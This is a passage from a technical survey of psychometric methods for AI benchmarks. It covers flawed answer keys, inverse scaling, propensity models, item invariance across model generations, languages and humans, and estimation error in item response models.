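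Outright reversals seem to be much rarer than the flags. Land and Bikel also kept discrimination positive, but they allowed a curve to fall in another way. For each item, they compared a curve that approaches 100 per cent at very high ability with one that approaches zero. The curve approaching zero fitted better for 6 of the 165 GPQA Diamond items (4 per cent) and for less than 1 per cent of the GSM8K and MATH items, which they used in multiple-choice form. Across all seven benchmarks, the figure was 5 per cent.

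The two studies are compatible. Most items that BSDProbe flags may have a local dip in a curve that rises overall, which Land and Bikel's comparison would not count. Their sample also included much stronger models, so near-random answers from weak ones had less influence, though still some. Land and Bikel warn that an item can appear reversed when weak models guess and strong ones agree on the same plausible wrong option.

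### Finding wrong answer keys

When stronger models score lower than weaker ones on a question, the answer key is often wrong, because stronger models more often give the right answer and lose the mark for it. On a TriviaQA question about which African country produces the most cocoa, the key accepts only Ghana. The three strongest Qwen3 models answered Côte d'Ivoire or Ivory Coast every time and scored 0, while the two weakest scored 19 and 20 out of 20. Hu and colleagues found a fault in one flagged item from each of their six benchmarks, but they don't report what share of all flagged items is faulty. Stronger models also score lower on some items that have no fault, and researchers have built whole tasks on which stronger models do worse.

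Hardy and colleagues used the signed isotonic R² to find flawed items, and this statistic also relies on monotonicity. For each pair of items, the analyst uses isotonic regression to predict the answers to one from the answers to the other. The value for the pair is the share of variance explained, with a plus sign if success on one item goes with success on the other and a minus sign if it goes with failure. An item's score is its average over all its pairs, and reviewers check the lowest-scoring items first. When both items are marked right or wrong, the value is the squared correlation with its original sign, so 0.4 becomes 0.16 and −0.4 becomes −0.16.

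The sign matters because a wrong key can produce strong negative correlations. Without it, −0.4 would also give 0.16, and the item would look as sound as its neighbours. (The published formula can't quite do this, because the best never-falling curve for a negative relationship is flat and explains nothing. To get −0.16, the analyst has to fit a falling curve when the correlation is negative.)

The new statistic isn't clearly better than older ones at detecting flawed items in AI benchmarks. The table gives the chance that each statistic ranks a randomly chosen flawed item as more suspicious than a randomly chosen sound one.

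| Statistic | High-school mathematics | GSM8K | MMLU (five subjects) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed isotonic R² | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Correlation with the rest score | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 2PL discrimination | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.84 |

Simple correlations are useful enough in practice for finding flawed items. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, searched nine benchmarks for items that correlate unusually weakly or negatively with other items or with the total score. Experts inspected the flagged items and found evident flaws in up to 84 per cent of them, depending on the benchmark. Truong and colleagues also show that two sound items can correlate negatively if a trait that helps with one hurts with the other, so a person still has to read each flagged item.

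### Are the violations large enough to change rankings?

Monotonicity helps justify ranking models by total score. Together with local independence and a single ability, it guarantees that respondents with higher totals tend to have higher ability. A few violations don't necessarily make the ranking unreliable, but Tijmstra, Hoijtink and Sijtsma noted in 2015 that there had been little research on how many would.

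A rough calculation suggests that reversed items, on which stronger models do worse than weaker ones, are more likely to change the ranking of two models when the models are close. Suppose 5 per cent of a benchmark's items are reversed, and the stronger model scores 30 percentage points below the weaker one on those items. If the stronger model is 10 points ahead on the other 95 per cent, it still leads by 8 points overall. If it is only 1 point ahead on the other 95 per cent, it finishes about half a point behind.

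On GSM8K, many models score above 90 per cent and about 5 per cent of the questions are invalid, so a few faulty questions can outweigh the real differences between models and change their ranking. Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, rose from third-last to second in one comparison after other researchers corrected the benchmark, though some of the invalid questions may not have been reversed.

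Hu and colleagues offer some evidence that removing the flagged items preserves model rankings. After removing them, they selected 100 of the remaining items from each benchmark, and these reproduced the full ranking of the six Qwen3 models exactly on five of the six benchmarks. However, they favoured items that clearly separated these same models in the expected order, which made a match more likely. When they used other models to select the MATH items, the rank correlation with the full benchmark fell to between 0.72 and 0.75. The four best Qwen3 models are within about 2 points of one another on MATH, so their order could easily change with a different choice of 100 items, whether or not any of those items violate monotonicity.

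## Why do better models sometimes do worse, and can a measurement model allow for it?

Larger language models usually do better than smaller ones, but on some tasks accuracy falls as models grow. Researchers call this inverse scaling. A wrong answer key can cause it, as with the stapling question from GSM8K, but it also occurs on questions with correct keys.

### Tasks that defeated larger models

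*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to collect tasks on which larger models do worse. Entrants submitted at least 300 examples of a task, with results from OpenAI's GPT-3 models. The organisers then ran the tasks on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that nobody could win by exploiting the quirks of one series of models. Of 99 submissions, 11 won a third prize, and none met the criteria for a higher one.

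To rule out wrong answer keys, McKenzie and colleagues had people answer a sample of examples from each winning task. These answers matched the key on 98 to 100 per cent of the examples. The organisers suspect four causes for better models doing worse, each illustrated here by an item from one winning task.

| Suspected cause | Item | Right answer | Tempting answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A memorised pattern overrides the instruction | Write a quote that ends in "heavy": Absence makes the heart grow… | heavy | fonder |
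| Imitation of human errors | If John has a pet, he has a dog. He has no dog. Does it follow that he has no pet? | yes | no |
| An easier task distracts from the real one | A beagle is not a type of… (dog or pigeon) | pigeon | dog |
| Misleading examples | After ten bets in which every wise bet won and every foolish one lost: David had a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5, and he won. Was he right to bet? | no | yes |

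The small models' success doesn't always reflect skill. In the logic task about John's pet, the right answer is "yes" in every example, so a small model that habitually answers yes gets full marks without following the argument. On the beagle question, small models guess and are right about half the time. Somewhat larger ones can identify a beagle as a dog but overlook the "not", so they do worse than chance.

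A model that also noticed the "not" would do better, and accuracy on several tasks did rise again at larger scale. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested Google's PaLM models on the 11 tasks. The largest was trained with about five times as much computation as any model in the contest. Accuracy fell and then rose on six tasks, rose throughout on one and kept falling on four. Even where accuracy recovered, the largest PaLM model was often no better than the smallest.

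Some of these tasks are now easy. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) gave nine of them to the reasoning models Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini. All three scored above 98 per cent on the logic task, and most were nearly perfect on the bets. But Claude Sonnet 4 did worse on the task with altered quotations when it used extended reasoning than when it didn't.

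### Size and reasoning length are not ability

The monotonicity assumption concerns θ, the ability an analyst estimates from a model's other answers. A large model that does worse than a small one on some questions violates the assumption only if the large model has the higher θ.

This distinction matters in reading *On the Limits of Scale* (Saxena, Suglia and colleagues, 2026), which compared 19 models that answer questions about images. The comparisons were all between models of the same family, with extended reasoning switched off. In 375 of 10,434 comparisons on narrow subtasks, or 3.6 per cent, the smaller model got at least five more questions right. The largest gap in the number of questions was on a jigsaw task, where a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters scored 84 per cent and one with 30 billion scored 60. But the smaller model also scored higher on the whole benchmark, by 66.4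 to 62.4 per cent. If the benchmark score is the measure of ability, the abler model did better on the jigsaws, as monotonicity predicts.

Other cases are more likely to be real violations, because the largest model in each family usually had the best or nearly the best overall score. For example, the Gemma 3 model with 4 billion parameters beat the one with 27 billion by 39 percentage points on 71 questions about basic economics. Faulty questions explain only a minority of the reversals. Three of the researchers checked 127 questions that a smaller model had got right and a larger one wrong, and judged 16 per cent to be ambiguous or marked with the wrong answer.

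Reasoning length is a separate variable. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that accuracy tends to rise with the length of a model's reasoning and then fall. But comparing short and long reasoning across different questions is misleading, because harder questions lead to longer reasoning. *ThinknCheck* (2026) gives this caution about its own finding that accuracy was highest at medium lengths.

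Gema and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing answers to the same questions. A typical prompt mentions an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant statements about probability, and asks how many fruits there are. The researchers sampled five answers to each question and ranked them by length. With five distracting statements, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70 per cent for the shortest answers to 30 per cent for the longest. This doesn't prove that longer reasoning caused the errors, since a model may reason for longer because it has already gone wrong. When the researchers set the reasoning budget themselves, R1 showed no such drop, but Claude Opus 4's accuracy still fell from nearly 100 per cent to between 85 and 90, which is better evidence that extra reasoning can reduce accuracy.

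In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) cut off individual chains of reasoning after each step and forced an answer. On a benchmark of diagrams, between 4 and 8 per cent of chains, depending on the model, reached the right answer and later lost it. Stopping every chain at its first right answer would have raised accuracy by nearly 10 points on average across their benchmarks. That figure is an upper limit, because knowing when to stop requires the answer key, and a lucky guess partway through counts as a solution.

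More reasoning is therefore not a sign of more ability. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites work by Wu and colleagues in which the best reasoning length became shorter as models became more capable. One model at two reasoning settings is best treated as two respondents, each with its own θ. If the model does worse on one item at the longer setting, this violates monotonicity only if that setting gives a higher θ on the other items.

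Larger models may also do worse because they give longer answers. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) examines 115 of 1,485 benchmark problems, chosen because small models did better on them than large ones. Asking for brief answers cut the gap on these problems from 44 to 15 percentage points, and the large models moved ahead on the GSM8K problems. The choice of problems exaggerates the effect. Some were included only because the large models happened to fail them under the original prompt, and almost any change of prompt would have led those models to solve a few of them. But chance should also have raised the small models' original scores on the selected problems, yet they lost only 3 points while the large models gained 26, so brevity probably did help.

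### What a falling curve can mean

If an analyst has confirmed that the answer key is right and that the models doing worse really are more able, the cause may be a second ability that works against the first. Completing the altered quotation requires following instructions, and knowing the original by heart interferes with that. Suppose the log-odds of success are a model's instruction-following skill minus the strength of its memory for the phrase. Two models with a skill of 1 and memory strengths of 0 and 2 will succeed 73 and 27 per cent of the time, respectively. If memory strength grows faster than skill as general ability rises, the success rate falls.

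A statistical model with two abilities, skill and memory, can represent an item on which better models do worse by giving it a positive discrimination on skill and a negative discrimination on memory. Among models with equally strong memories, success then rises with skill, as it should. The analyst needs enough items that separate the two abilities. Estimates will be poor if the abilities are nearly identical across models, as the STEM and non-STEM abilities on MMLU are.

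A falling curve can also come from a tendency, such as caution, for which more is not always better. Bolder models decline fewer questions, so they do better on answerable questions and worse on unanswerable ones, which they should decline. The total score is highest at some middle level of boldness, even though success on each kind of question only rises or only falls as boldness increases.

U-shaped items are harder to spot, because a logistic curve can't fall and then rise. For example, five equally large groups of models, at abilities of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, might solve a two-option item 50, 30, 10, 30 and 50 per cent of the time. The weakest models guess, the middling ones fall for the distractor, and the strongest are beginning to avoid it. The best-fitting 2PL has a discrimination of exactly zero and predicts 34 per cent for every group, as if the item had nothing to do with ability.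 Leaving out the strongest group gives a discrimination of about −0.4, which looks like a wrong answer key. Leaving out the weakest gives about +0.4, which looks like an ordinary item that doesn't separate models very well. None of the three estimates shows that the middling models do worst.

### Success inside an ideal band

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, propose an item response model for tendencies, which they call propensities. Each item has a lower limit l and an upper limit u, and a model is likely to succeed only if its propensity θ lies between them:

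P = A × σ(a′(θ − l)) × σ(a′(u − θ))

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), the same S-shaped function as in the 2PL. The first σ rises as θ passes the lower limit, and the second falls as θ passes the upper one. Both a′ and A depend on r = (u − l) / 2, half the width of the band. The slope, a′ = a + exp(1/r) − 1, is steeper for narrow bands, which keeps P near 50 per cent at both limits. The factor A = 1 / σ(a′r)² makes P exactly 100 per cent in the middle. As the upper limit goes to infinity, the formula becomes the ordinary 2PL.

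One of their items offers a choice of three cars. The yellow one has the best fuel efficiency, the red one is a little worse and the blue one worse still. A strong liking for red or for blue leads to the wrong car, and the item's band runs from −2 (a strong preference for blue) to +2 (a strong preference for red). With a = 1, the formula gives these chances of success:

| Propensity | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
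|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 17% | 54% | 90% | 100% | 90% | 54% | 17% |

The formula suits some items less well. Another question offers a guaranteed $500, a guaranteed $400, or a 75 per cent chance of $515, and its band for risk aversion runs from −1 to +3. The upper limit is there only because the rating scale stops at "+3 or above". Taken literally, it means that the formula gives an extremely cautious model (θ = 4) a 17 per cent chance of success, although extreme caution doesn't make the guaranteed $500 a bad choice. The formula also gives a perfectly neutral model a 90 per cent chance, lower than that of a slightly cautious one, although a neutral model should always answer correctly.

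GPT-4.1 set the limits by rating each item using written rubrics. The analyst then estimates a model's propensity from that model's own answers, without needing a population of other models. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues wrote 1,412 easy items on four propensities: preferring red to blue, avoiding risk, seeking company, and answering beyond one's knowledge. They tested ten models from six families (Llama, Gemma, Ministral, Qwen, Nemotron and versions of DeepSeek-R1), plus GPT-4o and o1. The models were given instructions that pushed each propensity to one of seven levels from −3 to +3.

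The measured propensity followed the instructed level closely in most cases, with a correlation of at least 0.9 in 37 of the 48 combinations of model and propensity. Seeking company was the exception, with only four of the 12 models reaching 0.9. The researchers attribute the low correlations to models resisting the instruction, but the formula may have caused some of them. When they told the Nemotron model to prefer solitude at level −2, its measured propensity was −0.78. At level −3 it was +2.74, which would make the model extremely sociable. GPT-4.1 searched for each limit by starting from zero and working outwards, so every band includes the neutral point. A model that fails nearly every item is therefore clearly far from neutral, but the formula can't determine in which direction, because it uses only whether each answer was right and not which wrong option the model chose.

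Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also tested whether propensities help predict which questions a model will get right. They used 360 questions about accompanying texts, half of which couldn't be answered from the text. A classifier given each question's demands on 18 capabilities reached an average AUROC (the chance of ranking a random success above a random failure) of about 0.68. Adding ratings for the propensity to answer beyond one's knowledge raised it to about 0.69. On six established benchmarks, adding propensities raised AUROC by 0.019 when the classifier had not been trained on the benchmark, with improvements for 10 of 12 models. It made no clear difference on benchmarks the classifier had been trained on.

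These gains are small, and they don't test the shape of the curve, because the classifier used the ratings and not the formula. Replacing each band with its midpoint lowered the AUROC by about 0.01 on both sets of questions, which supports having two limits, though not every version of the comparison was statistically significant. A midpoint can't distinguish an item on which only a neutral model will succeed from one where the propensity is irrelevant, because both can have a midpoint of zero.

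### What the alternatives give up

Psychometricians developed similar curves for attitudes. People who want taxes much higher and people who want them much lower will both reject the statement that taxes are about right. In an ideal-point model, the chance of agreement depends on the distance between the person's position and the statement's, and is highest when the two match. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues cite versions by Andrich (1988) and by Roberts and colleagues (2000). The analyst usually estimates the positions of both people and statements from many people's answers, whereas the ideal band relies on a rater to place the items. Attitude surveys can also include statements from across the whole range, so that even people with extreme views agree with some of them. This is harder with tasks that have right answers, because it would require questions where a strong bias leads to the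 right answer.

A nonparametric curve can take any shape if the analyst drops isotonic regression's rule that it never falls. The analyst then groups models by their score on the other items and plots each group's success rate on the item, smoothing the curve if necessary.

| Curve | Shapes it can show | What the analyst gives up |
|---|---|---|
| 2PL | steady rise or steady fall | any turning point |
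| Two abilities | rise with one ability, fall with the other | a single ranking of models |
| Ideal point | one peak | ranking people by how many statements they accept |
| Ideal band | one peak of adjustable width | limits learned from the answers |
| Nonparametric | any | precision, and a short description of each item |

Neither peaked curve fits a U-shaped item directly. An analyst could reverse the scoring, so that the band marks where models are likely to fail, but a nonparametric curve is the more natural choice, though it needs a lot of data. If 100 models are split into five groups of 20, a success rate of 30 per cent in one group has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so the dip from 30 to 10 per cent in the earlier example could easily be chance.

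Letting every item's curve take any shape would also make θ meaningless, for the reasons Wallmark and colleagues give. An analyst can avoid this by estimating θ only from items whose curves rise, and allowing free curves for the few items whose curves change direction. The free curves describe how models of a given ability behave on those few items, without affecting the ability estimate.

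## Do questions keep their difficulty when the test-takers change?

Analysts usually estimate an item's curve from one group of models and then use it to score others. Hofmann and colleagues estimate item difficulties and discriminations from 102 models, then hold them fixed when they score a new model. *tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) estimates a model's MMLU score from 100 chosen questions instead of about 14,000. These methods assume parameter invariance, meaning that the items work the same way for the new models.

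### Agreement up to a straight line

Two calibrations of the same items can give different numbers even if invariance holds, because each one sets its own scale. If an analyst replaces every ability θ with kθ + c, where k is positive, each difficulty b has to become kb + c and each discrimination a has to become a/k. The probabilities then stay the same, because

(a/k) × [(kθ + c) − (kb + c)] = a(θ − b)

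Suppose three items have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1 on a scale where a first group of models has a mean ability of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. On the same scale, a second group has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If an analyst calibrates the items on the second group alone and again sets the mean to 0 and the standard deviation to 1, this changes the scale by k = 2 and c = −2. The difficulties become −4, −2 and 0, and the discriminations halve.

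If the two sets of difficulties are plotted against each other, the points should therefore lie on a straight line, apart from estimation error. An item off the line is harder or easier for one group, relative to the other items. Researchers often summarise the plot with a correlation, which is 1 if all the points are on a rising line. But if every item became one unit harder for the second group, the correlation would still be 1, and the answers would look the same as those of a group one unit less able.

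If the statistical model doesn't fit every group of test-takers, its estimates of a question's difficulty depend on which group took the test. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) warns about this problem.

For example, suppose three four-option items have true difficulties of −2, 0 and 2, and each has a discrimination of 1 and a guessing floor of 0.25. An analyst who ignores guessing fits one-parameter curves, first to a weak group whose members all have an ability of −2, then to a strong group whose members all have an ability of 2. Even if the analyst knows these abilities exactly, the fits will give the following difficulties.

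| True difficulty | Estimate from the weak group | Estimate from the strong group |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | −2.5 | −2.3 |
| 0 | −1.3 | −0.3 |
| 2 | −1.0 | 1.5 |

In the weak group, the hardest item looks only slightly harder than the middle one because nearly everyone is guessing on both. The two groups' difficulty estimates are therefore not linearly related, even though the items work identically in both groups. Leaving a second ability out of the model can have the same effect if the groups differ in that ability.

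### Random halves and model generations

Paquin and Jain randomly split their 1,000 open-weight models into two halves and used each half to estimate the difficulty of all 14,042 MMLU items. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.992, so the choice of 500 models from this pool hardly affects them.

However, both halves contain the same mixture of models, so their agreement can't show whether difficulty is the same for different kinds of model. Suppose a question about a deck of cards has a difficulty of −1 for the half of pupils who play cards and 1 for everyone else. Any two random halves of a large sample will then give an estimate near 0, which is wrong for both groups. Near-copies also raise the agreement in the MMLU data, because variants of the same base model end up in both halves. The same limit applies to *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, a 2026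 paper that finds 12 models of varied capability are enough for stable difficulty estimates.

Paquin and Jain also calibrated the items separately on 99 early models (Pythia, Falcon and Llama-2) and 606 more recent ones, including Llama-3, Qwen2 and Gemma. The correlation between the two sets of difficulties was 0.832. Estimation error would have limited it to about 0.967 even if the true difficulties had agreed perfectly, so the corrected correlation is 0.832 / 0.967, or 0.86.

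This agreement is strong, but individual items can still shift considerably. With a correlation of 0.86, an item's difficulty for recent models typically differs from the value predicted from early models by half a standard deviation, or roughly 1.1 units if the standard deviation is about 2.2, as in the full calibration. For an item with a discrimination of 1, that shift would change a 50 per cent chance of success to 75 or 25 per cent.

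Some of the disagreement may come from the statistical model rather than the items. The 2PL makes no allowance for guessing, and weak early AI models probably guessed more. Paquin and Jain also found that fitting the Rasch model to the same answers gave difficulties that correlated at only 0.894 with the 2PL estimates. Changing the statistical model therefore moved the estimates almost as much as changing the generation of AI models did.

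The Llama-2 and Llama-3 cohorts both predate models that reason at length before answering. Extended reasoning could make a long calculation much easier without helping a model recall an obscure fact, which would change the order of difficulty. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that old calibrations will hold for reasoning models.

Questions calibrated mostly on open-weight models can also be used to measure closed ones. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) combines MMLU results from Hugging Face's leaderboard with results from HELM, a Stanford collection that includes closed models such as GPT-4. Most of the data used to calibrate the questions comes from the leaderboard, so the ability estimates for closed models depend on the questions being about as hard for them as for open models.

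Paquin and Jain tested individual items for differential item functioning (DIF), which occurs when respondents of equal ability but from different groups have different chances of success. Using the Mantel–Haenszel method, they sorted models into ten bands of ability, compared two groups' odds of success within each band, and combined the results. By the usual classification, a difference is moderate once the odds ratio reaches about 1.5, as when 60 per cent of one group succeed and 50 per cent of the other. When they compared three other model families with 319 Llama models, 43 per cent of items showed moderate or large differences for Mixtral, 45 per cent for Solar and 30 per cent for Yi. In all three comparisons, the rate was about 7 percentage points higher for STEM items than for other items.

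Those rates probably overstate how much the families differ, because each family contains many near-copies. If a base model happens to succeed on an item, most of its variants will too, and the item will seem unusually easy for the whole family.

### The same questions in other languages

Translation offers another test of invariance. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) gave 102 models the 250 MGSM mathematics problems in 11 languages. They also gave 103 models 400 questions from Global MMLU, a translated version of MMLU, in seven languages. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters. A model working in Swahili may differ from the same model working in English as much as two groups of pupils differ from each other, although strictly only the questions changed.

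Dhar and colleagues calibrated each language separately. The table gives the average rank correlation between pairs of languages for each item parameter. The last column compares random halves of the models, 51 models each, within a single language.

| Parameter | MGSM, between languages | MMLU, between languages | MGSM, between halves in one language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty (one-parameter model) | 0.50 | 0.52 | – |
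| Guessing floor (three-parameter model) | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| Discrimination (2PL) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.61 |

The difference between 0.61 and 0.10 is good evidence that item discrimination is not invariant across languages, and estimation error can't explain most of it. An item that separates strong models from weak ones in German may not do so in Thai.

There is no comparable split-half check for difficulty, but its standard error can be estimated. With about 100 models, the standard error for an item of middling difficulty is around 0.25 units, so chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 0.3 between two languages. Dhar and colleagues found that the difficulty of the MGSM items they tested shifted by an average of 1.14 units relative to English. Related languages agreed better than distant ones, with a correlation of 0.72 between German and Russian but 0.19 between French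 and Telugu.

The MMLU figure of 0.52 may be too low. Dhar and colleagues selected half of the questions by difficulty, and for most combinations of language and subject area, that half ranked the models exactly as the full set did. That would be very unlikely unless nearly all the models had the same result on each discarded question. Such questions can't be reliably ordered by difficulty from these data, which lowers the correlation between languages.

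Dhar and colleagues also tested individual items for DIF. They used the quarter of items whose difficulty rank varied least across languages as anchors, which link the two scales being compared, and tested the rest. On average, 48 per cent of the tested MGSM items and 32 per cent of the tested MMLU items had shifted significantly relative to English. The MGSM rate would be 36 per cent across all 250 problems if none of the 63 anchors had shifted. On MMLU, the rate ranged from 21 per cent for Spanish to 69 per cent for Swahili.

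STEM questions had the most consistent order of difficulty between languages, which Dhar and colleagues take as a sign that translation affects them less. Yet STEM also had the highest share of questions whose difficulty shifted, at 45 per cent, while the humanities had the lowest, at 24 per cent. Both results may arise because models' answers to STEM questions vary more. That would make the estimates of difficulty less noisy, so the rankings would agree better and the test would detect more of the real shifts.

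### People and models

Lalor and colleagues placed a language system on a human scale, which required assuming that the test questions work the same way for people and software (invariance). *Position* (2025) objects to using human tests on AI partly because the tests' parameters come from a specific human population. It uses a personality questionnaire as an example.

He-Yueya, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Psychometric Alignment*, used invariance to measure how closely language models resemble people. They estimate the difficulty of the same questions separately for people and for models, then correlate the two sets of estimates. To see what the correlation can detect, they simulated two groups of 200 respondents and 50 questions. The correlation averaged 0.95 when every question was equally difficult for both groups, and 0.87 when five questions differed in difficulty. It fell to 0.81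 when ten differed, so a correlation of about 0.8 is compatible with a fifth of the questions having changed in difficulty.

The study's mathematics data were a sample of 150 pupils, mostly aged 11 or 12, and 50 multiple-choice questions from the online platform Eedi. A mixed group of language models from the time of the study agreed poorly with the pupils about which questions were hard. Asking models to answer as particular kinds of pupil improved the agreement, but it remained far below the agreement between two groups of pupils. Smaller models tended to match people better than larger ones.

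One reason for the mismatch is that a question's difficulty for models can depend on things that make no difference to people. He-Yueya and colleagues cite McCoy and colleagues' finding that GPT-4 counted much less accurately when the answer was an uncommon number, such as 29, than when it was a common one, such as 100. People's accuracy tends not to depend on how common the number is.

Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025), in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, compared 18 models with people on 549 questions from the US National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) and 504 Cambridge reading questions for learners of English. They correlated the probability that a model gave to each question's right option with the share of people who chose it. They averaged over four orders of the answer options and adjusted each model's overall confidence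 to match the human answers as closely as possible.

Correlations were highest for the easiest Cambridge questions, between 0.32 and 0.56 depending on the model. They were mostly weaker for the other questions, and no higher for larger models than for smaller ones. In a separate analysis using NAEP's item response curves, some models were more confident on the fourth-grade history questions that pupils found harder.

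The study gives only indirect evidence about invariance because it compares one model at a time with a whole population. A single pupil's confidence would also predict a year group's success rate imperfectly. Säuberli and colleagues report that human answers correlate at nearly 1 with the predictions of NAEP's curves, but those answers are averages over many pupils, so a single respondent can't be expected to match that correlation. A more direct test would calibrate the questions on many models, as He-Yueya and colleagues did.

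Newer models aren't necessarily better at judging what people find difficult. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) asked models to label the difficulty of questions from a large reading and writing test. GPT-4.1 did best, with an agreement of 0.578 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The more advanced GPT 5.4 tended to underestimate difficulty. Judging a question is a different task from answering it, but the result suggests that a model's labels can't replace calibration on people.

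### Failures that come from estimation

Poor estimates can make two calibrations disagree even when invariance holds. Jiang and colleagues studied this problem with simulated data, in which the true parameters are known. They took item parameters and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks, generated answers under three item response models, and compared four estimation tools across 18,000 conditions.

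Two of the four tools are classical. Marginal maximum likelihood finds the best-fitting item parameters by averaging over an assumed distribution of abilities, usually a bell curve. Markov chain Monte Carlo draws thousands of plausible sets of parameters and summarises them. The other two are faster. Variational inference approximates the range of plausible values with a simpler distribution, and a neural pseudo-Siamese estimator trains one network to estimate abilities and another to estimate item parameters.

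Jiang and colleagues found that the classical tools can become infeasible on large benchmarks. Faster tools can handle the data but may give unreliable item parameters and rankings when there are few models or when abilities don't follow a bell curve.

Even with 100 models, an item's difficulty can be hard to estimate if their abilities are clustered. Suppose 50 models have an ability of −3 and 50 have an ability of 3, and the item has a discrimination of 1. If its difficulty is 0, about 2 of the weak models and 48 of the strong ones should solve it. If its difficulty is 0.5, 1 or 2 of the weak models and about 46 of the strong ones should, so the answers barely distinguish the two difficulties. If all 100 models had an ability of 0, the same change in difficulty would lower the expected number of successes from 50 to 38.

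The choice of fitting method also affects results on real data. Dhar and colleagues fitted the same item response models to the same answers with variational inference and with a method that searches for the single most probable set of parameters. The two methods' difficulty estimates agreed well in the one-parameter model, with a mean rank correlation of 0.93, but were essentially unrelated in the three-parameter model, at −0.06. For discrimination in the two-parameter model, the correlation was only 0.13, because variational inference had pushed the values towards zero. An analyst who used one method for English and the other for German could mistake these differences for an effect of language.

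If item parameters don't carry over between random halves of the same pool of models, estimation error must be the cause. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split the models in their safety data this way and picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half. In the other half, those items kept only 28 per cent of their discrimination on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and 38 per cent on HarmBench. Some had high estimates by luck, since an item's estimated discrimination can grow without limit when it happens to separate the models perfectly. Adding priors, which pull extreme estimates towards typical values, raised the figures to 68 and 76 per cent.

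The number of respondents needed depends on the statistical model and the data. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) cites 200 as the usual minimum for a stable 2PL. It tested only 15 models, and its 2PL never converged, giving difficulty estimates from −32 to 25. He-Yueya and colleagues needed at least 150 pupils for stable one-parameter difficulties on the Eedi questions, and used 500 people for a language-learning dataset in which 87 per cent of answers were correct. Many AI studies have only about 100 models, which may be enough to rank questions roughly by difficulty but is risky for selecting them by discrimination. The findings of Jiang and colleagues imply that no minimum number is safe without checking how abilities are distributed.

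### Which comparisons survive

Partial invariance means that some questions keep their parameters across groups and others don't. The safest comparison is to rank similar models that answered the same questions in the same language, because this doesn't require parameters from another group.

Model rankings can also stay similar when the language changes. Dhar and colleagues used one language to select half the questions by difficulty, then ranked models on those questions in another language. For models left out of the calibration, the typical rank correlation with the full benchmark in the second language was 0.95 on MGSM and 0.88 on MMLU. But random halves of the MGSM questions gave about 0.96, because almost any selection of that many questions will rank the models similarly. The high correlations therefore don't prove that difficulty carried over.

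Comparing different families of model on the same questions is riskier, and the risk depends on whether shifts in item difficulty cancel out. Suppose 300 of 1,000 equally discriminating items are each one unit harder or easier for one family. If the directions are random, the average difficulty will typically change by only about 0.02 units. If all 300 are harder, it will rise by 0.3 units, and the family's ability will appear about 0.3 units too low. Short adaptive tests are more vulnerable to these shifts, because with 9 shifted items in a test of 30, even random directions would typically change the average by 0.1 units. Adaptive tests also give different models different items, so errors in difficulty can affect some models more than others.

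To measure the gap in ability between two groups, an analyst needs anchor items known to be equally hard for both. A stable ranking of questions by difficulty doesn't show this, because every question could be one unit harder in Swahili without changing their order. An analyst can still report that a model got 80 per cent on a school exam and the average pupil 60. But placing the model on the pupils' ability scale assumes that the questions are as hard for it as for them, and the poor agreement on the Eedi questions is a reason to doubt that.

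## What does a chance of success mean for a test-taker that can be asked again?

An item response function might give a respondent a 70 per cent chance of solving an item, but a person usually answers an item only once, and the answer is either right or wrong. Psychometricians have interpreted the 70 per cent in two ways. They can't decide between the two by retesting people, because taking a test changes the person, but evaluators can give a language model the same item again.

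### Repeating a test with the memory erased

Astronomers measure a star's position many times and treat the average as the true position, because the errors in separate measurements are unrelated. Classical test theory, an older alternative to IRT, borrowed this idea. It defines a person's true score as the average score over endless repetitions of the same test. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2002) point out in *Functional Thought Experiments* that the idea doesn't work for people, because they learn, get tired and become familiar with the test.

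In their 1968 textbook, Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick got around this problem with a thought experiment by the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld. An interviewer asks a Mr Brown many times whether he favours the United Nations, washing his brain after each answer so that the next is independent of the earlier ones. Mr Brown isn't sure what he thinks, so his answers vary. The proportion of favourable answers is his probability of giving one.

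In *An Individualistic Approach to Item Analysis*, Rasch contrasted intelligence tests with perception experiments, in which a researcher can show a person the same stimulus many times and estimate the chance of each response directly. Intelligence test results improved somewhat after one repetition, and Rasch expected people to recognise some questions after a few more. He therefore assumed that the chance of success depends on one number for the person and one for the item. Analysts can estimate these numbers from the answers of many people who each answer each item once.

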